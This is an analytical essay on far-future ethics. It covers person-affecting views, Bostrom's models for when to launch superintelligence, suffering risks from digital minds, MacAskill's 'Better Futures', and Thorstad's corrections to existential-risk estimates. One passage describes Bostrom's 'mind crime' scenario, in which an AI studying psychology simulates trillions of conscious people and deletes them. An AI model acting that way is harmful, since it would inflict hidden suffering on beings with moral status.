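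Bostrom accepts in a footnote to his 2003 paper that any action with a significant effect on the future will change which sperm fertilises which egg, so it typically won't raise or lower any future person's well-being. Over long periods, then, almost nobody counts as someone who will exist whatever we do. The problem arises immediately for newly designed minds, because engineers who choose a program for a mind with a well-being of 3 over a program for a different mind with a well-being of 9 have harmed no one.

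The philosopher Johann Frick tries to keep Narveson's neutrality while avoiding these results. He starts from an asymmetry that many people accept: we have reason not to create miserable people, but no reason to create happy ones merely because they would be happy. He compares this to promising. Someone who can't keep a promise has a reason not to make it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, he argues, our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing. Someone who is going to create a person anyway still has reason to create the one who will fare better, which deals with the resource case. A drawback is that how good an option is can depend on which others are available. Creating a child at welfare level 3 is permissible if the only alternative is having no child, but not if creating a child at level 9 is also possible.

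On Frick's account, failing to create happy lives is not a waste, however many there could have been. Frick has separately argued that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake. This is a reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't grow with the number of descendants, so one lasting, flourishing planet might be enough to satisfy it.

The asymmetry can also lead to stronger conclusions than its supporters want. If one in a billion of 10^58 lives were miserable, those 10^49 lives would count against creating that future, and the happy lives would not count in its favour. Some defenders reply that happy lives can offset miserable ones without being a gain in themselves.

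### What people alive today could gain

Bostrom argued in 2003 that person-affecting utilitarians should still care a great deal about colonising space. He first supposed that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit. Extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people living at the time, or 240 billion years of life in total. He considered this loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't outweigh every other concern.

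But he thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 percent chance that a breakthrough, such as a halt to ageing, would let some current people survive until then. They might use the new resources to expand their minds and live for billions of subjective years. A 1 percent chance of a billion years equals 10 million expected years, 250,000 times the 40 years each person would otherwise have.

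This depends on whether extra years keep their value. Bostrom pointed out that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, and extra years may likewise add little to a very long life. If years beyond the first thousand added nothing, the 1 percent chance would be worth only 10 years. But Bostrom also wrote that it is "by no means clear" that the benefits of health and greater mental powers must level off.

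A person-affecting utilitarian, who doesn't count creating happy lives as a gain in itself, still has an enormous stake in avoiding catastrophe. They also have a reason to hurry that the total view lacks, because people who die before humanity reaches the stars gain nothing from it. Bostrom concluded that such a utilitarian must weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.

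### Bostrom's surgery

Twenty-three years later, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) worked out this trade-off for artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate a life lasts 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

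(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version uses yearly death rates m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and quality weights q₀ and q₁ for a year of life. At a constant death rate m, a person expects 1/m more years, worth q/m after adjusting for quality. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀, which gives

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

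Bostrom leaves out future generations and everything he calls "arcane", including digital minds with moral status, aliens and infinite ethics. His calculations therefore exclude the 10^58 simulated lives and treat the deaths of 8 billion people as equivalent to the end of humanity. He doesn't present this as the correct way to decide, and says that the analysis alone implies no particular policy.

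### How long to wait

Waiting could make the launch safer. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe, P, falls at a continuous yearly rate r through safety research. Each year of waiting then saves r × P of the 1/m₁ years that a successful launch would bring, and people also live through that year. But a fraction m₀ of them die before the launch. The gain and the loss balance when

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

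The best policy in this model is to launch as soon as the risk is at or below that level. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for several starting risks, and the risk at which waiting should stop under his formula. The entry for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year differs from the one he published. He printed 14.3 years, but a commenter noticed that his formula gives 31.4.

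| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | At once | At once | At once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Delays are short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done. They are often short when safety improves slowly too, because waiting achieves little. This second result is strange. In the top row, launching is the best choice under the model despite a 69 percent chance of killing everyone, because most people would die before the odds got much better.

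On this view, when the risk is low, a year's delay reduces life expectancy by about 34 years, while lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14, enough to justify a delay of about five months. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, where only the total number of lives mattered, the same reduction in risk justified a delay of more than 10 million years. If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay under the person-affecting model is eight months. A total utilitarian would wait about 160 years if each year of delay lost a billionth of the future, or about 50 if waiting also added a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000.

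Bostrom then adds further assumptions, and some results change a great deal. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If future years are discounted by 3 percent, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, and if extra years have diminishing value as well, the best wait is 4.4 years. His other results change less, particularly when safety improves quickly.

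The best launch time also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch is best for someone who expects to live another five years, while a four-year wait is best for someone who expects to live another sixty. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who are often old or ill, would usually favour an earlier date.

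His more detailed model separates the time until such a system exists from any pause before people deploy it widely. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the real system. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system would otherwise take five years to arrive but developers can speed it up, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

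Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on his assumption of a burst of progress. Many of the recommended pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly the points at which he assumed progress slows. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to military projects or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

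### Objections and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom's work has strongly influenced his thinking about AI, but the 2026 paper dismayed him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom argue for rushing and then disown the conclusion as merely what one moral view implies. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he fears what policymakers would do if they took the calculations literally.

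Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible position, so its implications are worth knowing. He said analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it, much as a patient can study the odds of an operation and still have the final decision. When the researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom conceded this was plausible.

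Kulveit's main objection was that existing people want more than years of good life, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which he hasn't done.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was harsher, calling indifference to future people "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive stayed happy until they died. Bostrom said governments come closer to serving current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Another commenter supported Bostrom by citing falling birth rates and the survey by Schubert and colleagues. Habryka answered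 that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. This seems right, and the survey doesn't refute it, because its participants still thought people should prevent extinction.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results. One commenter recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the future. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

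Habryka also argued that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling everything on a slim chance of immortality. If the prize is 1,400 years of life, the gamble is justified only when the chance of success is at least 3 percent, and no earlier generation had reason to believe its chance was that high. The objection is stronger against the 2003 version, because if the prize is a billion years and every year counts equally, a chance of one in 25 million is enough to justify risking everyone's life.

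It can be unclear from an average who benefits. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that under the model it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find abhorrent. Another asked what happens if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to roughly one in 80,000.

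Several critics said Bostrom gave too little attention to other ways of saving the people alive now, such as research on ageing or preserving brains at low temperatures. He had modelled a fall in death rates but not its likelihood. If medicine alone raised the average remaining life to 200 years, the eight-month wait in the earlier example would become nearly 16 years. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait. He added that if people could become safe individually and collectively without superintelligence, the person-affecting view would favour developing it much more slowly and cautiously.

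## Whether the simulated lives would be good

On the total view, filling galaxies with simulated minds is a gain only if their lives contain more good than bad. In 2003 Bostrom called it "a weak assumption" that these lives would be worthwhile, because people commonly think even today's lives are worthwhile and an advanced civilisation could probably provide minimally good conditions.

Human lives today are limited evidence about simulated ones, because most people can own property and quit a job they hate, while a simulated mind might be able to do neither. Bostrom's other point is about what a civilisation could provide, but whether it would provide it depends on who controls the computers and why they run the minds.

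### Minds that belong to someone else

Suppose a company runs simulated copies of a skilled worker. Each copy costs $1.00 an hour to run and does $1.10 worth of work. Adding a copy earns the company ten cents an hour whether the copy enjoys the work or hates it. The copy's feelings affect the company's decision to add it only if unhappy copies work less well, if the owner or customers care how copies feel, or if the law regulates how copies are treated.

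In an essay in the series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse consider a future where people own digital minds as they own software today. They argue that such minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they didn't suffer. Owners might start a mind for one task and delete it afterwards, which would mean death on an enormous scale if deletion counts as death. Owning a being with moral status might also be wrong, even if it likes its work.

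MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that digital minds would win better treatment as oppressed people often have, by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do either, and people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

Farm animals are the closest existing example of minds that are cheap to produce and that others own and use, and they have been treated badly. But a farmer has to spend money on more space and slower growth to give a chicken a better life, while the designer of a digital mind might be able to make it enjoy its work at no extra cost. Even slight concern for the digital mind's welfare could therefore be enough to give it a good life.

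### How suffering could reach an astronomical scale

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives a probability of about 70 percent that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He leaves happiness out of the comparison, so this isn't an estimate of the chance that the future will be bad on balance. His main reason is that life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of starlight, and using the rest would multiply the number of thinking beings. Suffering would grow too, unless it was extremely rare among them.

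The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, uses the term "s-risks" for events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. An s-risk can occur in a future that is good overall. In their example, 10^25 unhappy beings exist alongside 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but there are about 10^14 unhappy beings for every person who has ever lived.

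In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a danger he calls "mind crime". An AI studying human psychology might simulate trillions of people in enough detail to make them conscious. It could subject them to all kinds of experiences and delete them once it had learned enough, much as laboratories kill rats after an experiment. People outside might not notice, because this would happen inside the AI's own computations.

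The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds deliberate cruelty, of the kind dictators have practised. The table lists the mechanisms these writers name.

| Mechanism | How it would cause suffering | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading wildlife | Settlers seed planets with animals, most of which die young and in pain | Tomasik |
| Simulations | Someone simulates evolution, past societies or wars in enough detail that the participants feel pain | Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk, Bostrom |
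| Suffering subroutines | Parts of larger programs learn through something like pain | Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Workers | The machines that build and maintain a civilisation are conscious and badly off | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Extortion | One group threatens to create suffering because another group cares about it | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Cruelty | Powerful agents cause suffering on purpose | Center on Long-Term Risk |
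| Unknown causes | Future discoveries allow kinds of suffering that nobody has thought of | Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk |

Spreading wildlife probably matters least. In the discussion under his 2025 forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one, even within the solar system, because digital beings could use the sunlight that misses the Earth. This argument doesn't apply to simulated wildlife, which could run on the same computers as other digital minds.

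Althaus and Gloor accept that each scenario is speculative, but argue that only one needs to occur to cause astronomical suffering. If there were ten independent mechanisms, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The mechanisms may not be independent, though. If they all required rulers who didn't care about suffering, the chance could be close to 5 percent.

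Althaus and Gloor also mention that some prominent effective altruists expect a million times as much happiness as suffering. They find this far too confident, though they also expect more happiness than suffering on average. They add that a few unlikely but wonderful futures may account for most of that average. For example, with a 1 percent chance of a future worth +1,000 and a 99 percent chance of one worth −1, the average is about +9, even though the future will almost certainly be bad.

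Tomasik also asks whether aliens would use the same galaxies if we didn't. Suppose colonisation by aliens would cause one unit of suffering, and colonisation guided by human values only half a unit. Our expansion might stop being guided by human values, in which case it would cause as much suffering as the aliens'. Tomasik sets the chance of this at 50 percent for illustration, though he suspects that is too low. The expected suffering from our expansion is then 0.75 units, so expanding reduces expected suffering only if the chance of aliens taking our place is above 75 percent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident.

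### Pain and pleasure per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman calls computers that produce as much pain as possible per unit of energy "dolorium", the counterpart of hedonium. Let H be the units of pleasure that hedonium gets from each joule, and D the units of pain that dolorium gets. If a civilisation spends E₁ joules on hedonium and E₂ on dolorium, the net total is

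H × E₁ − D × E₂.

Shulman leaves out all other minds because they would produce far less pleasure or pain per joule. The default expectation is that H equals D, since pleasure and pain make similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. The total is then positive whenever more energy goes to hedonium than to dolorium. Shulman thinks fairly weak benevolence could ensure this, as could selfish agents who turned themselves into hedonium.

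If D were ten times H, a civilisation would have to spend more than ten times as much energy on pleasure as on pain for the pleasure to outweigh the pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses an Epicurean view that nothing is better than the absence of pain. On that view, H would be zero and no amount of hedonium could compensate for pain. Knutsson adds that even if both kinds of computer used energy equally well, the pain-producing kind might be cheaper or easier to build.

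Motives may matter more than efficiency. A commenter on Shulman's post predicts that competition between settlers would leave little hedonium or dolorium, because groups that used their resources for pleasure would lose ground to groups that used them for growth. Whether total welfare was positive or negative would then depend on how ordinary workers and subroutines felt. The commenter also expects hedonium and dolorium to appear in the same futures, because a threat to create pain is useful only against someone who cares about it, and powerful hedonists would give their rivals a reason to make such threats. Another commenter asks whether threats of extreme pain would be any more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

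### How 1 percent could cancel the rest

Suppose that using all of a civilisation's resources as well as possible would be worth +1. A share b goes to creating suffering, and each unit of resources spent this way does w times as much harm as the best use would do good. The rest goes to good uses, but these may achieve only a fraction e of what the best use would. The total is

(1 − b) × e − b × w.

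If b is 1 percent and the other 99 percent is used perfectly, the total is zero when w is 99. The table shows other combinations that give a total of zero.

| Harm per unit, w | Efficiency of the other 99 percent, e | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +0.98 |
| 10 | 100% | +0.89 |
| 99 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | −0.001 |
| 1 | 1% | −0.0001 |

The value of w depends on how much computing it takes to produce suffering and on how much moral weight suffering has. MacAskill estimates, allowing for uncertainty about ethics, that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. That weight isn't nearly enough to cancel the good if the rest of the resources are used perfectly. In the last row, suffering gets no extra weight, but the other 99 percent of the resources is used so inefficiently that the total is still slightly negative.

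A civilisation would probably also produce accidental suffering inefficiently, which would lower w. An unhappy worker bot, for example, would use much of its computing power for work. Suffering is most likely to approach the maximum if someone creates it on purpose.

Some views are far more sensitive to small amounts of suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a view on which good things and bad things each have a ceiling, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the ceiling for good. If bad things have equal weight, one star's worth of them among 10^22 stars would cancel at least half of the best possible value. They compare this to the world spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent of its $400 trillion wealth on bad things, but the correct figure is about four millionths of a cent.

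### Why optimists expect better

Many people want happiness and would spend resources on it, while very few want suffering for its own sake. Most suffering would therefore be a by-product, and people would have some reason to reduce it. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge this argument but reply that good values don't guarantee good outcomes. Technology has made most human lives better, but it has also made factory farming possible.

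Trade could reduce the suffering of simulated minds even if most people stayed indifferent to it. Suppose running programs without suffering subroutines took 1 percent more resources. A minority with 2 percent of all resources could supply the extra for everyone else and still have about half of its own left. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the gains from such moral trades could be enormous, because advanced AI could make contracts reliable and negotiation easy.

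Tomasik favours a similar bargain today. He thinks people who want to reduce suffering have almost no chance of preventing space colonisation, so they would do better to accept it in exchange for safeguards, such as limits on cruel simulations, and to stay on good terms with its supporters.

But bargaining allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Although trade would reduce suffering that nobody wants, threats could lead people to create suffering deliberately and make it as bad as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that existing laws against blackmail don't cover every harmful threat and that a clear rule might be hard to write. They consider the problem important but haven't studied it in depth, and little has been published about it, partly because discussing threats could encourage them.

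### Surviving and flourishing

A future could contain almost no suffering and still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. F is the value of the future if we do, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which is defined as one better than 99.99 percent of the ways things could go. A future is worth 10 percent of the best one if getting it for certain is as good as a 10 percent chance of the best one and a 90 percent chance of extinction.

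If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, the expected value is 8 percent. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of two points. Raising F to 100 percent would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio of the two gains is

S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F),

which is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. Someone who gives humanity only a 5 percent chance of surviving but expects survivors to achieve 10 percent of the possible value would therefore see survival as the bigger problem.

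F could be as low as 10 percent because even a very good future might fall far short of the best one possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth and beyond. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what the affectable universe allows. A larger civilisation might still lose most of the possible value by choosing the wrong kind of life. Rich lives full of friendship and achievement would waste most of the resources they used if only pleasure matters, while a universe of blissful machines would miss almost all the possible value if friendship and achievement matter in themselves.

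In one illustrative model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The average value is about 0.03. One future in a thousand exceeds 0.48, and only about 1.5 percent reach even half that.

The independence assumption has a large effect on the average. A society wise enough to get one thing right would probably do better on the others too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average would be one-sixth, or about 0.17. Adding independent factors lowers the average, to about 10^-20 with 66 of them. The model shows how one serious mistake could ruin a future, but it is not much help in estimating F.

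In his exchange with Beckstead, Bostrom suggested that many good civilisations might eventually agree on what is best and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, because even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

They are more hopeful about trade. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. But this wouldn't work for two groups that both wanted every galaxy for different purposes. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1 percent. These arguments raised his estimate to about 10 percent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent.

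### Objections to the "Better Futures" argument

In the five-factor model, no future is worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum critique, calls this a major mistake, because a civilisation could easily spread suffering wildlife or mistreat its digital minds. If one of the five factors could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the average value of the future would fall from 0.03 to zero. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and didn't consider them very unlikely.

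Another objection in the critique is that we may not be able to predict the effects of our actions. A space treaty signed now, for example, might prevent a better one later. MacAskill considers this kind of difficulty the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that improving the future is roughly as important as making sure there is one.

A participant in the discussion thread questioned whether to aim for a near-best future at all, suggesting that if we will probably miss such a narrow target, it may be wiser to look for reliable improvements to the society we have. MacAskill's practical advice is similar. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best future looks like, and would aim for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is low, many futures remain open, and society makes major decisions thoughtfully.

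Moorhouse also argued that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be bleak, because it could still be far better than the world today and all the joy in it would be real.

A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* pointed out that survival itself could be bad, particularly if people create digital minds to use them. In MacAskill's formula, F, the value of the future if we survive, would then be negative, and raising S, the chance of survival, would lower the expected value of the future. MacAskill agreed that this was important and said it was part of why he did the work. He added that a world that only narrowly escapes catastrophe is more likely to be going badly in other ways, such as a war between great powers. Promoting flourishing can also backfire. Another commenter noted that giving digital minds rights to protect them from harm could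 leave humans vastly outnumbered and without power.

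## Whether very large numbers should settle decisions

Bostrom used his 2013 total of 10^52 simulated lives to compare reducing existential risk with saving people today. Even after giving the total only a 1 percent chance of being right, he concluded that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

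That reduction is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20, so his inputs give

10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

His published comparison comes to 10^20 lives, which is ten billion times too low, so correcting it strengthens his point. He made a similar comparison using only the 10^16 lives possible on Earth, in which reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^8 lives.

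Bostrom also thought that the direct benefit of saving a billion people would almost certainly matter less than the side effects on existential risk, good or bad. With 10^50 expected lives at stake, a change in risk of one part in 10^41 matters as much as a billion lives. Nobody could tell whether the rescue would raise or lower the risk by so small an amount, so the calculation, taken literally, makes it unclear whether saving a billion people is good.

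The same difficulty affects any claim to have reduced risk by 10^-20. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a disaster a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis is wrong is often larger. Suppose scientists put the risk from an experiment at one in a trillion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they made a serious error, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if they did, the true risk is about one in a million. Likewise, if a safety project is estimated to reduce risk by 10^-20, the chance that it will backfire for some reason its planners overlooked is far greater than 10^-20.

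### The maxipok rule

Bostrom advised people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity to follow maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule is easier to apply than a full calculation, because people can compare projects by their effect on that chance without estimating how many lives the future will contain.

Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so under maximin we should do whatever would be best if we were all about to die, which Bostrom said would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow.

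Maxipok treats all acceptable futures alike. Suppose one project raises the chance of an acceptable future from 80 to 81 percent, and another leaves the chance at 80 percent but makes every acceptable future twice as good. Maxipok favours the first, although the second adds 80 times as much expected value. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, argues against maxipok on the grounds that many projects rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for someone who cares mainly about the far future. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. He offered the rule as an aid to setting priorities and wrote that there are clearly other moral ends.

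### Thorstad's three corrections

Counting very large numbers of future lives can make safety work look very cheap. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved, while bed nets against malaria cost about $5,000. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but thinks that such calculations are often too optimistic by many powers of ten.

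One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the risk over the whole future. If the risk is r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. Bostrom's 10^16 people on Earth would live over a billion years, or ten million centuries. Cutting the total risk over that period by 10^-8 means that humanity must end up with at least a 10^-8 chance of lasting the full billion years. At a constant risk, this requires

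(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8, so r ≈ 1.84 × 10^-6.

That is a risk of about one in 540,000 per century. Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10^-6, a small error that doesn't affect the argument. Many researchers who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent this century, roughly 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds negligible would therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, which every later generation would have to maintain.

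| Time | Chance of lasting at 20% risk per century | At 1% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 11% | 90% | 99.999% |
| 100 centuries | 2 × 10^-10 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 centuries | 10^-97 | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| 10 million centuries | 10^-969,000 | 10^-44,000 | 0.005% |

People today can do something about the risk of catastrophe in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably very little about the risk a million years from now. Thorstad compares keeping the risk low for that long to a coordination problem between generations. If our generation faces a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to face no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million. Each of them would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none could punish its successors for carelessness.

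Another mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the dangers that a project leaves in place. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and the risk is always r. If we lower this century's risk by f and leave later risks unchanged, the expected gain is

v × f / r.

Removing all of this century's risk makes f equal to r, so the gain is v, the value of a single century. The future could have room for a billion more centuries, but humanity would probably die out long before reaching most of them, so they hardly affect the result.

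Thorstad applies this reasoning to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its level, with 10^16 years of human life at stake. They used three methods to estimate how often such catastrophes would occur.

| Expected catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | With a 20% total risk per century | If the spending also helps only this century |
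|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 1.6 × 10^-6 to 8 × 10^-5 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $63,000 to $3.1 million |
| 5 × 10^-5 to 1.4 × 10^-4 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

The first row has $0.50 where Thorstad has $5, because the stated inputs give the lower figure. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity costs far less than that per year of life in most of the original estimates, but in none of the estimates in the last column.

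If the risk of existential catastrophe is permanent, a higher risk makes it less valuable to prevent any one catastrophe, because another will probably follow. Yet people who want more work on existential risk often stress how dangerous the world is.

Thorstad's remaining correction is that Bostrom estimates how many people a region could support, while demographers estimate how many people there are likely to be. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 today, and many countries are already well below the roughly two needed to keep the population stable. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

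A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At that rate, each generation is about 80 percent as large as the one before. If the next generation has about four billion births, the total number of future births is 4 billion ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 20 billion.

Fertility could recover if groups that still have large families come to dominate the population, or if technology makes raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the most fertile groups, and that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. This is reasonable evidence about the next century or two, but much weaker evidence about the next ten thousand years, since no one has observed a modern society for nearly that long.

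Thorstad leaves simulated minds, which would have no fertility rate, out of the demographic estimates. But he notes that designers could program them to value expansion, so they might be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. He draws the uncomfortable implication that people who want enormous populations may have reason to favour the safety of digital minds over that of humans, and leaves readers to judge it. Shiller's forecasts suggest, however, that demand could limit the number of simulated minds.

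### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad argues that if risk is high now, the only clearly viable way to defend the claim that safety work has astronomical value is to suppose that the risk will soon fall by many powers of ten and stay low. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Ord and others have defended. On this view, we are living through a dangerous period between acquiring the power to destroy ourselves and learning to control it.

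"Soon" can mean a fairly long time when the totals are large. Each century at 20 percent risk multiplies the chance of survival by 0.8, so it would take about 600 such centuries to reduce 10^58 possible lives to a single expected one. But afterwards a civilisation could run a risk of only about one in 460 million per century to have an even chance of lasting the 32 billion years for which a typical star shines.

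Spreading to other stars might make this possible, because survivors could resettle the places a local disaster had emptied. But hostile AI or an engineered disease might spread as far as people do. A century ago hardly anyone could have imagined the dangers that most worry researchers now, so future technology may bring new ones.

In December 2025 a defender of Bostrom's reasoning replied that Thorstad's corrections remove too few powers of ten to matter. The defender supposed a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance that, having avoided one catastrophe, we would reach it before another killed us. Together these reduce the value of safety work by a factor of 100. If there is also only a 1 percent chance that a civilisation will try to create as many happy lives as possible, the value falls by another factor of 100. This leaves 10^26 of the 10^30 lives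 in Bostrom's example.

This reply is strong because the level of future risk is uncertain. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk will be 20 percent in every century, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will fall almost to zero after this one. The chance of surviving a billion years is then about 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 percent, although it would be 10^-969,000 if the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent. The expected total therefore remains very large unless one is almost certain that risk never falls, or has some reason to think that larger futures are proportionately less likely. Some people think our early place in history is such a reason.

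Simulated minds also allow a short-lived civilisation to contain enormous numbers of lives. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, one star can run 10^25 minds at a time. Suppose that humanity needs ten centuries to build the computers, and that the risk stays at 20 percent per century forever. Humanity then has an 11 percent chance of getting that far, and if it does, it lasts another four centuries on average. The expected number of lives is still about 4 × 10^24, hundreds of millions of times Bostrom's total for a billion years on Earth.

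Thorstad's corrections therefore most weaken the case based on biological people on Earth. Someone who expects simulated minds can accept a bleak view of the risk and still get astronomical numbers. But they must also assume that such minds would have experiences and good lives, and that someone would choose to run them. As one critic of the December reply pointed out, people who reject those extra assumptions will find the case for safety work much less attractive than the original.

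### How quickly our influence fades

Reducing risk this century benefits the far future only if the effects persist. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tries to measure how quickly they fade. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life.

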